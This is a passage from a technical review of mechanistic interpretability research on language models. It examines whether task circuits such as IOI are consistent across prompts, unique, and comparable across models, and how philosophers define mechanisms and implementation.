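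The components found depended heavily on the scoring method. When Li and Subramani replaced EAP-IG with relevance patching, the contrast between components and neurons remained, although the specificity gap for components rose to 5.4 points. But the two methods' component circuits for the same task had an average Jaccard index of only 0.23, compared with 0.56 for the EAP-IG circuits of two different tasks. Some of the consistency may therefore come from the scoring method's tendency to pick certain components whatever the prompt.

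### Finding the groups from the data

The studies above compare prompts whose templates the researchers already know. In their work on data-driven circuit discovery, Rai and colleagues ask whether the model's activity could reveal which prompts belong together.

They first show that a circuit can have a high faithfulness score even when its dataset mixes mechanisms. In Llama-3.1 8B they found one circuit for addition and another for a task about boxes, where the prompt lists the object in each box and the model has to name one of them. The addition circuit had a faithfulness score of 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on boxes. The box circuit scored 0.60 on boxes and 0.12 on addition. They then combined the two datasets in equal parts and ran the usual search. Because the search averages over examples, it joined the two mechanisms into a single circuit, which scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on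 boxes. Of its edges, 28% belonged to both of the separate circuits, 70% to only one of them and 2% to neither.

Addition and boxes are clearly different tasks, so Rai and colleagues next compared 136 pairs of variants of the same task, across four tasks and three models. They found a circuit for each variant and counted it as transferring to the other variant in the pair if it was as faithful there as that variant's own circuit, allowing for sampling noise.

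| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Objects in boxes | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Only the seven pairs in the last column are strong evidence of different mechanisms. Where just one circuit transfers, the mechanism for one variant may include the mechanism for the other, or the two may partly overlap. The drop in score can still be large. In Qwen2.5 7B, a circuit found on questions about the first object in a list scored 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. However, every circuit for continuing a repeated sequence transferred, so changing the surface of the prompts does not always lead to a new circuit.

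Before the usual search, their method records which edges carry 99% of the total score on each prompt and groups prompts with similar sets of edges. It then finds a circuit for each group. On the seven pairs where neither circuit transferred, the grouping placed all the IOI prompts, and between 87% and 99% of the box prompts, in groups dominated by their own variant. For four of these pairs, the circuits found for the groups clearly covered different variants. Splitting the prompts at random gave the same result for two of the seven.

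For the other 129 pairs, the groups were not consistently more informative than random ones. Rai and colleagues also set the number of groups in these tests themselves, because the method split the data too finely when it determined the number automatically. They treat the groups as hypotheses to check, which seems right. The method can recover large differences deliberately built into a dataset, but it has not yet been shown to find subtle ones nobody suspected.

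### How regular must a mechanism be?

Choosing P means deciding how often a part must appear before it belongs to the mechanism for a task. Philosophers of science have long disputed a similar question. *Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines mechanisms as entities and activities organised to produce regular changes, where "regular" means that a mechanism works "always or for the most part in the same way under the same conditions".

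Critics replied that some mechanisms fail more often than they work. An electrical signal that reaches the end of a nerve cell often releases no neurotransmitter, yet biologists still speak of the mechanism of release. Andersen (2012), in *The Case for Regularity in Mechanistic Causal Explanation*, keeps the regularity requirement but loosens it. She argues that regularity comes in degrees and can occur at different places in a mechanism, so an account should specify how regular a mechanism is and where. She also argues that without any regularity, we could not distinguish a mechanism from the causal processes around it or use it to support generalisations.

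*Ephemeral Mechanisms and Historical Explanation* (Glennan, 2010) goes further and allows mechanisms that exist only once. A chance arrangement of people and events can produce a historical outcome and never recur. Only the interactions between the parts must follow general patterns.

On Glennan's view, a circuit that appears on a single prompt can be a mechanism. Machamer, Darden and Craver did not propose a number, but the phrase "for the most part" in their definition suggests a threshold above one half, which is less strict than requiring a part to appear on every prompt (P = 100%). Andersen's position fits the data best, because the useful result is the whole set of reuse scores, which no single threshold conveys. The scores are high for components, low for neurons, and fall at different rates as P rises.

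The comparison is limited because P isn't measured "under the same conditions". Suppose a head belongs to the circuit whenever the right name comes first and never when it comes second. Across a balanced set of prompts, it appears 50% of the time. A nerve ending that releases neurotransmitter half the time under identical conditions would get the same score, even though its releases may be unpredictable and the head's presence is fully predictable from the name order.

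A neural network run twice on the same prompt gives essentially the same activations, so a frequency below 100% always reflects some difference between prompts. The difference may be trivial, such as a component falling just below the cut-off for the top 10%, or it may be a condition that someone can state, such as name order. Reporting that condition is much more informative than choosing a lower P.

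### A circuit for each family, or none for the task?

Given these results, Franco and colleagues propose describing families of prompts, with a representative circuit for each. Rai and colleagues likewise want to define a circuit's scope by the examples that share a computation, instead of by a task label chosen beforehand. Either approach replaces "GPT-2 small has an IOI circuit" with narrower claims, such as "when the right name comes second, head 9.9 finds it through this signal". These claims are still type-level and are easier to test.

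Wu and colleagues are more pessimistic. They conclude that finding a comprehensive circuit for a task may be impossible, because people can express a task in unlimited ways and nobody can check every template. This matters most for attempts to control a model. In one of their examples, a circuit that should have encouraged plural verbs encouraged singular verbs when they patched it from one prompt into another.

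Other researchers had trained transformers on computer code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, which gives smaller task circuits. Wu and colleagues also tested whether these circuits are smaller because the model merges its separate methods for different templates into one. They used two coding tasks, closing a quotation with the right kind of mark and continuing after "else" or "elif". The sparse models still used different circuits for different templates. Overlap between templates increased with sparsity, but for the quotation task, overlap between the two unrelated tasks increased by a similar amount. The model may therefore have been using the same few neurons for more purposes rather than merging its methods.

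Even if a task has an unlimited number of templates, they may share a small number of circuits. In GPT-2 small, thirty combinations of wording and name order produced only two main families of circuits. If most new wordings produced circuits in one of those families, a short list of circuits could cover the task. This is less likely in Pythia-160M, where the circuits depended on the wording and each new template might add another family. Nobody has yet tested enough templates to know whether the number of families levels off.

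Wu and colleagues also suggest defining a task as the set of prompts that use the same circuit. Each task would then have one circuit by definition, and the open question would be which prompts belong to which task. For IOI in GPT-2 small, checking which name comes first is enough to answer this. In Gemma-2 2B, neither name order nor wording shows which circuit a new prompt uses, so the only known way to find out is to run the model on the prompt and trace the circuit.

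## Can several different circuits be equally good for the same prompts?

Circuits can differ because the prompts differ. In GPT-2 small, for example, the IOI circuits for the two name orders are different. But even for a fixed set of prompts, several subgraphs of one model may pass the same test.

Suppose that four edges each supply 0.6 units of evidence for the right answer, and that the model gives that answer when the total exceeds 1.0.

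| Edges kept | Evidence | Right answer? | Share of the full evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 0.6 | No | 25% |
| Any two | 1.2 | Yes | 50% |
| Any three | 1.8 | Yes | 75% |
| All four | 2.4 | Yes | 100% |

Any two of the four edges are enough, but one is not, so there are six minimal circuits, one for each pair. Two researchers could find circuits with no edge in common, and both circuits would give the right answer on every prompt. Testing more prompts wouldn't show which circuit is correct if the edges behave the same way on all of them. All four edges are active in every run, unlike backup heads, which contribute little until the main heads fail.

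The six circuits tie when scored by accuracy, since each pair of edges reaches 100%. But each pair supplies only half of the evidence, so a researcher who wanted to reproduce the full 2.4 would need all four edges.

### Every explanation of a small network

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data, under stated assumptions, allow only one value for it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether mechanistic explanations are identifiable. They trained networks small enough to test every circuit. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes XOR, which equals 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

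They tried two strategies. One was to find a circuit that reproduces the network's output and then interpret its neurons. The other was to choose an algorithm and then look for neurons that behave like its variables.

To find circuits before interpreting them, the researchers ran each subgraph as if it were a separate network, and 85 of them computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to interpret each neuron as a logic gate. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one is 1 and 0.9 when both are. If values above 0.3 count as "on", the neuron is an OR gate, but if only values above 0.7 count, it is an AND gate. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. Starting with a hypothesised algorithm and then looking for it in the network did not give a unique answer either. With only two candidate algorithms, 159 mappings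 onto the network passed the standard test perfectly.

The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 in networks with two neurons per layer to 910,000 in networks with five, and no network had exactly one. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number, but this effect levelled off at about four gates.

The counts overstate the disagreement somewhat, because Méloux and colleagues did not require circuits to be minimal. In the four-edge example, counting every circuit that works would raise the total from six to eleven. XOR is also an easy test to pass, since it has only four combinations of inputs. But the researchers also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

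### Searching for circuits with little overlap

Nobody can enumerate the circuits of a language model, so Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 small for circuits that do the same task with different edges. They mostly looked for "sheaves", subgraphs that can do the task alone, with all edges outside them set to zero. Many circuit tests instead give the outside edges values from other prompts.

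The search gives every edge e an adjustable number l_e. A function σ converts it to a value between 0 and 1, roughly the probability of keeping the edge. The search then adjusts these numbers to minimise

loss = L_task + λ₁ L_sparsity + λ₂ L_complete + λ₃ L_overlap

L_task falls as the subgraph gets better at the task, and L_sparsity penalises large subgraphs. L_complete penalises a subgraph if the rest of the model can still do the task without it. The λs set the weight of each penalty. L_overlap is the new term. If R is the set of edges in sheaves already found and |E| is the total number of edges, then

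L_overlap = (1/|E|) × (sum of σ(l_e) over the edges in R).

Keeping an edge from an earlier sheaf therefore increases the loss, which pushes the search towards other edges.

For IOI, the search found sheaves of 1,158 and 1,289 edges, out of about 32,500 in the model. Both scored the right name above the wrong one on every prompt, but they shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges in the two combined. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. On eight other sets of prompts, which tested grammar and Python documentation, pairs of sheaves had accuracies between 91% and 100% and overlaps between 5% and 11%.

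The two IOI sheaves shared 64% of their components, so they differ more in their connections than in their components. However, each sheaf included about 70% of all components, and two random sets of that size would overlap by about 54%.

Chen and colleagues then ran the search 20 times. The sheaves had an average of 929 edges and an average accuracy of 99.6%. Together they used 7,382 edges, but only 11 belonged to all 20. Those 11 edges alone had an accuracy of over 90%, so by this measure they can do most of the task, although the researchers take the small overlap as evidence against a common core.

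### A sheaf with three edges

Within the 11 shared edges, Chen and colleagues found a chain of three that still worked:

input → first MLP block → value input of head 10.7 → output

The chain preferred the right name on 86.7% of prompts. Removing any one of its edges from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, so the model doesn't need any single one of them. Removing any two reduced accuracy to about 31%, which is worse than guessing. Removing one edge already breaks the chain, so the extra damage from removing a second must come from other paths that include these edges.

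Removing all three edges from the sheaves already found reduced their average accuracy to 52.3%, about chance. New searches that excluded the three edges never reached 80% accuracy. But when the researchers treated the two name orders as separate tasks, they found sparse, accurate circuits for each without the chain. The chain may matter only for a circuit that must handle both name orders.

### Does the intact model use these routes?

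The accuracy of a sheaf measures how well its edges do the task when all other edges carry zero. Chen and colleagues describe the alternative sheaves as "already present and active during standard model operation", but this doesn't follow from their accuracy. The search selects edges that do the task in a model with about 97% of its connections removed, where activations may be very different from normal, so it may find a route that the intact model does not use.

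The three-edge chain could be such a route. Head 10.7 is one of Wang and colleagues' negative name movers, which normally lower the logit of the right name. In the chain, the head receives no query or key input, so it has to spread its attention evenly over the prompt. If it lowers a name's logit a little for each mention, it lowers the logit of "John" twice as much as that of "Mary", because "John" occurs twice, and "Mary" ends up with the higher logit. The chain would then get the right answer by counting how often each name occurs. This is a conjecture from the head's known role, but it would explain how three edges can do so well.

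As their main control, Chen and colleagues removed a sheaf from the full model and tested what was left. Accuracy fell to about 46% for the two IOI sheaves, so the intact model depends on some of the edges in each. It may not depend on many, because removing two edges of the chain is enough to break the model. The search also optimised for this result, through L_complete.

The same control counts against treating the two sheaves as independent mechanisms. Removing the first leaves 1,193 of the second's 1,289 edges in place, but the model fails anyway. Either the second sheaf needs the edges it shares with the first, or other parts of the model interfere with it.

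In further controls, the circuits differed even without the overlap penalty. Two searches from different random starting points produced IOI sheaves with an overlap of 18.5%. Chen and colleagues also ran ACDC, varying only the arbitrary order in which it tested heads in the same layer. The resulting circuits averaged 353 edges, and 174 edges appeared in all of them.

With a third method, Edge Pruning, a stricter score left less room for alternatives, which fits the four-edge example. When the circuit only had to choose the right name, the least similar pair of IOI circuits overlapped by 6.4%. When it had to match the full model's probabilities for every possible next token, the lowest overlap was 34%.

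Another useful control would be to run the same search on an untrained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends such comparisons. Its title refers to a study in which a standard analysis of brain scans showed a dead salmon apparently responding to photographs. If the search also found accurate sheaves in a GPT-2 with random weights, their accuracy would be poor evidence about what the trained model had learned.

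Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, looked for alternative circuits while leaving most of the model intact. The prompts were two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and then to Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a prompt that asked only the first step. This usually made the model rank the first-step answer ("Simba") above the final answer ("Scar"). Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. On the Lion King question, the smallest subset that changed the ranking had four neurons in Qwen3-1.7B, seven in Gemma-3-1B and eight in Llama-3.2-1B.

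In many cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the preference. Among the questions on which the full group worked, this was true of 3 out of 10 in Qwen, 7 out of 10 in Llama and 7 out of 8 in Gemma. Although either subset can change an answer, the model may not use them to produce one.

Separate subsets were more common when the model's original preference was weak (13 of 15 cases, compared with 4 of 13 when it was strong). Yavuz describes this finding as exploratory, and arithmetic may explain part of it. If the neurons' effects are additive, two separate subsets can each overturn a preference only when the whole group's effect is more than twice the size of the preference.

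### A counting argument

Chen and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect many circuits. Suppose each edge adds a fixed amount to the logits, so a circuit's effect is the sum of its edges' contributions. The range of possible sums can be divided into boxes of width δ. If there are more circuits than boxes, at least two circuits must share a box, so their logits differ by at most δ. If there are enough circuits, at least one pair sharing a box must have few edges in common. If the model prefers its answer by a margin of more than 2δ, changing the logits by at most δ cannot alter the answer.

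The assumptions are strong. Treating effects as sums is reasonable for small changes to the intact model, but a sheaf is a large change because it leaves out nearly all the edges. Two circuits in the same box are only guaranteed to agree with each other, and both could be wrong. The theorem separately assumes that their logits stay close to the full model's.

Each additional prompt also multiplies the number of boxes by at least two. The proof uses a simplified graph in which GPT-2 small has 156 edges, and therefore 2¹⁵⁶ possible circuits. For more than 156 prompts, the count no longer guarantees that any two circuits share a box. A finer graph would raise this limit. The argument mainly shows how non-uniqueness could arise, and the evidence that it does arise in GPT-2 comes from the experiments.

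### Claims that depend on the procedure

If several circuits pass the same test, the one a researcher reports depends partly on the extraction procedure. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, studied which conclusions change with the procedure. They trained transformers to predict the next step of short proofs in Lean, a language for formal mathematics, and required most of the weights in some of the models to be zero.

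An ordinary model and a model with 75% of its weights at zero at first seemed to use largely the same attention heads, but most of this overlap came from how tied heads were ordered. Sheng and Fu listed the ten heads with the most connections in each model's circuits, and the lists had an average Jaccard index of 0.666. Many heads had equal scores, and the procedure took tied heads in numerical order, which favoured the same heads in both models. Breaking ties at random lowered the index to 0.028, although the circuits had not changed. The overlap between groups of connections was also low, at 0.163, compared with 0.155 for groups drawn at random according to their scores.

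Claims about circuit size held up better. Sheng and Fu ranked three ways of preparing a model for reinforcement learning by the proportion of the model's components that ended up in the circuit. The ranking stayed the same when they repeated the extraction, and when they treated a head's query and key as two nodes instead of one. It changed for one type of circuit when they allowed less loss of performance. Sheng and Fu point out that a stable ranking of sizes doesn't mean the procedure finds the same components each time.

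A third claim was about proofs that combine several rules. The models that improved most on these proofs through reinforcement learning also had the largest share of components absent from the circuits for the individual rules. This pattern comes from only two training conditions, but an intervention on a sparse model supports it. Removing the extra components reduced accuracy on combined proofs from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, depending on the task, while accuracy on the individual rules stayed at 99.5% or higher.

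Sheng and Fu recommend reporting the extraction rule, the pruning threshold, the tie-breaking rule and a random baseline. The tie-breaking rule matters because, in the first result, it alone made two models appear to share most of their leading heads.

### One circuit, all of them, or a stricter test?

One response is to accept that circuits are useful but not unique. Chen and colleagues treat each circuit as one valid realisation among many. Méloux and colleagues note that, on a pragmatic view, an explanation only has to help people predict or control the network. But circuits that do equally well on one test can fail on another. In the four-edge example, someone who found only edges 1 and 2 would expect the model to fail without them, yet edges 3 and 4 would still supply 1.2. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that different defensible choices of analysis produced circuits that were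 not functionally interchangeable. A circuit's success at one use is therefore weak evidence that it will work for another.

Another response is to treat the whole set of equivalent circuits as the finding. "Any two of these four edges are enough" describes the example better than any one of the six pairs. Real models may contain similar redundancy. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites evidence that several pathways in Llama-2 7B write the answer at the same time. But researchers can't list every circuit in a model of this size. They would also need to exclude routes that work only after pruning, or the set would describe what parts of the model can do in isolation rather than how the model works.

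The remaining option is to look for stricter criteria that only one circuit meets. Preferring the smallest circuit is not enough, because the six pairs are the same size. Méloux and colleagues also found that sparsity could not identify a single explanation in their networks. They suggest requiring an explanation to account for the parts it leaves out, or to pass several kinds of test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* similarly recommends more targeted interventions where a network has several sufficient pathways.

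Wang and colleagues' completeness test is one such criterion. In the four-edge example, only the circuit with all four edges still matches the model no matter which edges we remove from both.

Stricter criteria tend to produce larger circuits, which are harder to understand. In the Edge Pruning experiment, matching the full model's probabilities increased the average IOI circuit from 320 edges to 499, and the circuits were still not all the same. Méloux and colleagues also consider that there may be no criterion that gives a unique answer. They compare the problem to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions.

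## When do two circuits count as the same mechanism?

Two circuits for the same task may have few parts in common, either because the model has two mechanisms or because it has one mechanism that several different subgraphs can capture. A type-level claim needs a rule for telling these cases apart.

### Four rules that can disagree

Researchers use at least four rules, often without saying which:

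- Same components: both circuits consist of the same heads, MLP blocks and connections.
- Same behaviour: both give the same outputs for the same inputs.
- Interchangeable states: an internal state from one can replace the matching state in the other, and the rest of the computation still works.
- Same algorithm: both go through the same intermediate steps.

In a task from *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, the network has to determine whether a list of n numbers contains each number from 1 to n exactly once. For n = 3, the list [3, 1, 2] passes and [1, 2, 2] fails. One network might sort the list and compare it with [1, 2, 3]. Another might only check for duplicates, because three different whole numbers from 1 to 3 must include all of them.

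Each pair of rules can disagree, as these partly idealised cases show:

| Rules | A case where they disagree |
|---|---|
| Components and behaviour | Two of Chen and colleagues' IOI circuits share about 4% of their edges, but both prefer the right name on every prompt |
| Components and states | A name mover and its backup are different heads, but write "Mary" to the residual stream in the same form, so either output can replace the other |
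| Components and algorithm | Two models copy text by the same steps, but with heads in different layers |
| Behaviour and states | Two networks both sort the list and always agree, but store the sorted list in different forms, so swapping it breaks the computation |
| Behaviour and algorithm | A sorting network and a counting network always agree |
| States and algorithm | A sorting network and a counting network store their final "yes" or "no" in the same form, so swapping it works, although the earlier steps differ |

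The last case shows that the result of a swap depends on where in the network it happens. Any two networks whose outputs have the same form will pass if the swap comes late enough.

### The clock and the pizza

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known case of networks that behave the same but compute differently. The researchers trained small transformers on modular addition, in which numbers wrap round as they do on a 12-hour clock, so that 9 + 5 = 2. The networks learned to add correctly, but some used an algorithm the researchers named the clock, while others used one they named the pizza.

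Both algorithms place the numbers around a circle. On a 12-hour clock, 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. The clock algorithm adds the angles to get 420°, which is the same as 60°, or 2 o'clock. The pizza algorithm finds the midpoint between the two points, which lies at 210°, and doubles that angle to get 420° again. Adding the angles requires the network to multiply values from the two inputs, while finding the midpoint only requires an average.

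If a and b are the inputs and w is the angle between neighbouring numbers, the score for each possible answer c is

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

Both scores are highest when c is the right answer. But when two numbers are opposite each other, such as 9 and 3, their midpoint is the centre of the circle. The centre has no direction, so the pizza score is zero for every answer. The networks avoid this problem by using several circles that space the numbers differently, so that a pair nearly opposite on one circle is not opposite on another.

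The two networks behave the same if behaviour means their top answers, but not if it includes the size of their logits, which in the pizza network depends on the difference between a and b. The algorithm rule is similarly ambiguous, because "place the numbers on a circle, combine them and read off the answer" describes both networks. Neither rule gives a definite answer until someone specifies the level of detail.

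### Seventy-five circuits for copying

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether circuits with different components really do different things. Their task was to copy from a meaningless list, which consisted of five words, a sixth word to remember, ten unrelated words and then the first five words again. The model had to continue with the sixth word. (Every word was a single text token.)

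They sorted words into four bands by how often they occur in the models' training data, with the same mix of word lengths in each band. A fifth condition drew on all four bands, choosing common words more often. They ran ACDC three times per condition on each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, sampling new words each time. This gave 75 circuits.

The models seemed to treat rare and common words differently when their circuits were compared by components. In all five models, circuits from the same frequency band overlapped more than circuits from different bands, and in the four larger models the circuits for rare words were bigger. However, the difference in overlap was small. In the largest model, the average Jaccard index was 0.385 within a band and 0.366 between bands, so most of the variation appeared even when the researchers only resampled words from the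 same band.

The circuits were much more alike in behaviour, though not fully interchangeable. In the four larger models, a circuit's accuracy on the other conditions averaged between 86% and 95%, only two or three points below its accuracy on its own condition. In the largest model, however, circuits for rarer words scored 92.1% on more common words, while circuits for more common words scored only 71.7% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this asymmetry to the larger size of the rare-word circuits, which contain most of the edges in the others.

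The researchers also started from the edges found in all five conditions and measured how much accuracy improved when they added edges specific to one condition:

transfer efficiency = average gain on the other conditions / gain on the edges' own condition

In the largest model, adding the edges raised accuracy by 75.6 points on the condition they were found in and by 73.3 points on the others, a transfer efficiency of 97%. Transfer efficiency was lowest in the smallest model, at 81%. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by at most 3 points. But in every model, the reported gain equals the whole gap between the shared edges and the full circuit, so the test may have added all of the circuit's remaining edges, including some found in several conditions. If so, the result is good evidence that whole circuits transfer, but weaker evidence about edges found in only one condition.

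Whether the circuits can be said to share a core also depends on how many conditions an edge must appear in to count as shared. The edges found in all five conditions achieved 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model and 14% in the largest. Edges found in at least three conditions achieved at least 99% in every model above 70 million parameters. If several edges can do the same job, each search may keep a different one, and requiring an edge to appear every time would then exclude them all.

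### Testing connections or components

These scores come from edge-level evaluation, which keeps only the connections that the search selected and replaces all others with their values from a corrupted prompt. Source-level evaluation is more lenient because it keeps all of a component's outgoing connections if the search selected at least one of them. If the search selected one of a head's 100 outgoing connections, edge-level evaluation keeps only that one, while source-level evaluation keeps all 100.

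In the largest model, the edges shared by all five conditions had an accuracy of about 12% when scored at edge level and about 97% at source level, an increase of 85 points. In the smallest model, the increase was 22 points. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore recommend treating source-level scores as an upper bound. A high source-level score can show that a set of components is sufficient, but it can't show that the connections drawn between them are sufficient.

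### Swapped states and a control with two mechanisms

To test whether internal states were interchangeable, the researchers took the residual stream at the final position from a run on one band and inserted it into a run on another. The four larger models then output the word from the first run at least 94% of the time. Whether the two runs came from the same band made almost no difference.

This test is weaker than it sounds because the figures come from the layer where the swap worked best, which was the last layer in three of the five models. By the last layer, the residual stream largely contains the answer, and even two quite different mechanisms would have to write it in a form the model can convert into logits. Swaps in the first three layers never transferred the answer. The transfer results are therefore better evidence than the swaps that the bands share a mechanism.

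A failure to find two mechanisms means little unless the method can detect them where they exist. As a control, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers to follow two rules, with the first text token of each prompt determining which one applied. Under one rule, the model had to copy from the prompt, and under the other, ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, disabling attention heads in the later layers disrupted only the copying, and disabling the MLP blocks in those layers disrupted only the memorised answers.

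The usual tests detected the difference in all six models. The average Jaccard index was 0.789 between circuits for the same rule and 0.211 between circuits for different rules. Parts specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other, with a transfer efficiency of −0.06. But this was an easy case, because one rule depended on attention and the other on MLP blocks. The control does not show that the method would detect two mechanisms that use mostly the same heads.

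A smaller study of subject-verb agreement also found high transfer between frequency bands, although the rare-word circuits were not consistently larger. Both experiments used the same family of models and varied only word frequency. The copying experiment could also have missed a circuit's advantage on its own band if that advantage was smaller than about 1 to 3 points.

More importantly, the circuits did not specify the positions at which an edge mattered or the signals it carried. Two circuits could therefore pass the transfer tests even if a head received different signals in each, as head 9.9 does in GPT-2 small's two families of IOI circuits. The models' predictions did settle in later layers for rare words than for common ones.

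### The same circuit in another model

Comparing components works even less well between models. Heads in a layer have no natural order, so head 3 in one model has no particular reason to do the same job as head 3 in another, even if both have the same architecture and training data. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five "axes of correspondence" along which a finding might carry over:

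| Axis | What two models might have in common |
|---|---|
| Functional | Heads that do the same job |
| Positional | Heads for that job at a similar depth |
| Developmental | Heads that appear at a similar point in training |
| Relational | Heads that interact with similar other parts |
| Configurational | Heads that occupy a similar region of the space of possible weights |

Trott tested two of these axes, position and development, on "1-back" heads, which attend to the immediately preceding token. For each head, he calculated the average share of attention that went to that token in sentences from ten English stories. He did this at 16 points in the training of 36 Pythia models, with nine random seeds for each of four sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters.

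The heads appeared at very similar times. Strong 1-back attention usually emerged after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens. Its growth curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same size and 0.95 between sizes. In larger models it appeared slightly earlier, grew faster and reached a higher peak. The heads' location was less consistent. In the smallest models, for instance, they tended to form in either layer 3 or layer 4.

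Trott considers the objection that interpretability only aims to describe individual models, so its findings need not generalise. He replies that the field has long looked for universal circuits, and that without any, researchers would have to start again with every new model. Another objection is that automated tools could analyse each model separately. Trott argues that researchers would still need a vocabulary for describing how the results resemble one another. He also accepts that 1-back heads are a simple case in closely related models, but says that if generalisation is a realistic goal, it should at least be possible in this case.

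The most important objection is that only function matters when comparing two circuits. Trott concedes that function is probably the only strictly necessary axis. He treats the others as extra evidence, since two circuits with the same function seem more alike if they also develop in similar ways. However, his experiment measured only attention patterns, so it did not establish that the heads have the same function. Such comparisons are also difficult because few developers release several seeds or intermediate versions of a model, and the models they do release are not a representative sample.

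### The expected pattern without the expected effect

Attention patterns are an unreliable guide to function. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) searched three larger models for the kinds of heads found in the GPT-2 small IOI circuit: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, which uses only some of its MLP parameters for each token. Xu selected heads by their attention patterns and replaced their outputs with averages. The table gives the resulting change in accuracy in percentage points.

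| Pattern of the removed heads | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attend to the preceding text token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Attend to the right name (name movers) | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| Attend to the repeated name (S-inhibition) | −33 | −32 | +1 |

All three models gave the right name a higher logit than the repeated one on nearly every prompt, but a different group of heads mattered most in each. In Pythia, removing the heads that looked like name movers improved accuracy. In OLMoE, removing the S-inhibition heads barely changed accuracy but reduced the average logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95, so a study that reported only accuracy would have missed their effect.

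Xu concludes that the name-mover pattern in Pythia accompanies the answer without causing it, but another result in the paper makes this less certain. Removing the name-mover and S-inhibition heads together lowered accuracy by 53 points, compared with 33 for the S-inhibition heads alone, and made the model slightly favour the wrong name. The apparent name movers may contribute only when other heads fail, as backup heads do.

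The study as a whole also warrants caution because it is a single-author preprint and tests one trained copy of each model. Xu reports that GPT-2 small preferred the right name on only 57% of prompts, whereas Wang and colleagues found 99.3% on very similar sentences, a discrepancy that needs an explanation.

### Comparing algorithms without naming them

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva try to determine whether two models use the same algorithm without first working out what it is. They count two interpretations as equivalent if every model that fits one also fits the other. Their method estimates this as follows:

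1. It makes variants of each model by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave the algorithm unchanged.
2. It measures how well a linear transformation converts one model's internal states into another's.
3. It checks whether each model is closer to its own variant or to the other model.

If both models use the same algorithm, each should be closer to its own variant only about half the time. If s counts how often this happens in n rounds, with two comparisons per round, the score is

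congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|.

The score is 1 when each model is closer to its own variant half the time (s/n = 1), and 0 when each model is always closer to its own variant (s/n = 2).

Sun and Toneva tested the method on networks whose algorithms they knew. They wrote four sorting programs and two counting programs for the list task, turned them into transformers and made 100 variants of each. All the networks were at least 96% accurate. Congruity was high between variants of the same program, averaged 0.43 among the four sorting programs and was 0.01 between sorting and counting. The method thus distinguished algorithms that behaved almost identically and detected how similar they were.

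Sun and Toneva then measured congruity on IOI in GPT-2 and Pythia models, which earlier studies had found to use different circuits. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families, but 0.13 between them. They suggest that researchers could study a small Pythia model and apply the interpretation to a larger one. The families also differ in architecture and training data, so their internal states could differ even if they used the same algorithm. A pair of models from different families known to share an algorithm would be a useful control. The scores are also hard to compare between experiments. GPT-2's ordinary text prediction and its labelling of parts of speech had a congruity of 0.48, slightly more than the average among the sorting programs.

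Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, put the idea of learning from a smaller model to a practical test. They scored the importance of each head and MLP block in a small model and learned a matrix W that converts these scores into predictions for a larger one:

predicted scores in the large model = scores in the small model × W

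They trained W so that the components it selected would reproduce the large model's outputs, then tested it on a task left out of training. The circuits predicted for Llama-3 3B from Llama-3 1B had an average faithfulness of 0.44 across all circuit sizes, compared with 0.38 for circuits found directly in the larger model and 0.25 for a random matrix.

The prediction could succeed partly because W learns which components of the large model matter for most tasks. To check this, Shao and colleagues scrambled the small model's scores. Faithfulness fell from 0.51 to 0.34 on addition, so the small model's circuit contained useful information about the large model's. On IOI, faithfulness fell only from 0.31 to 0.28. Transfer also weakened as the size difference between the models grew, and it worked much less well between models in the Qwen-2.5 family.

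## What does it take for a network to implement an algorithm?

Whether two networks use the same algorithm depends on what it takes for a network to use one. An algorithm is a series of steps, so someone has to decide which activations in the network correspond to which steps. Philosophers faced the same problem with brains and computers, and their first answers were too permissive.

### A rock that runs a program

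One early answer was that a system implements a program if some mapping pairs its physical states with the program's states, and the two go through matching sequences (recounted in Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025, *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*).

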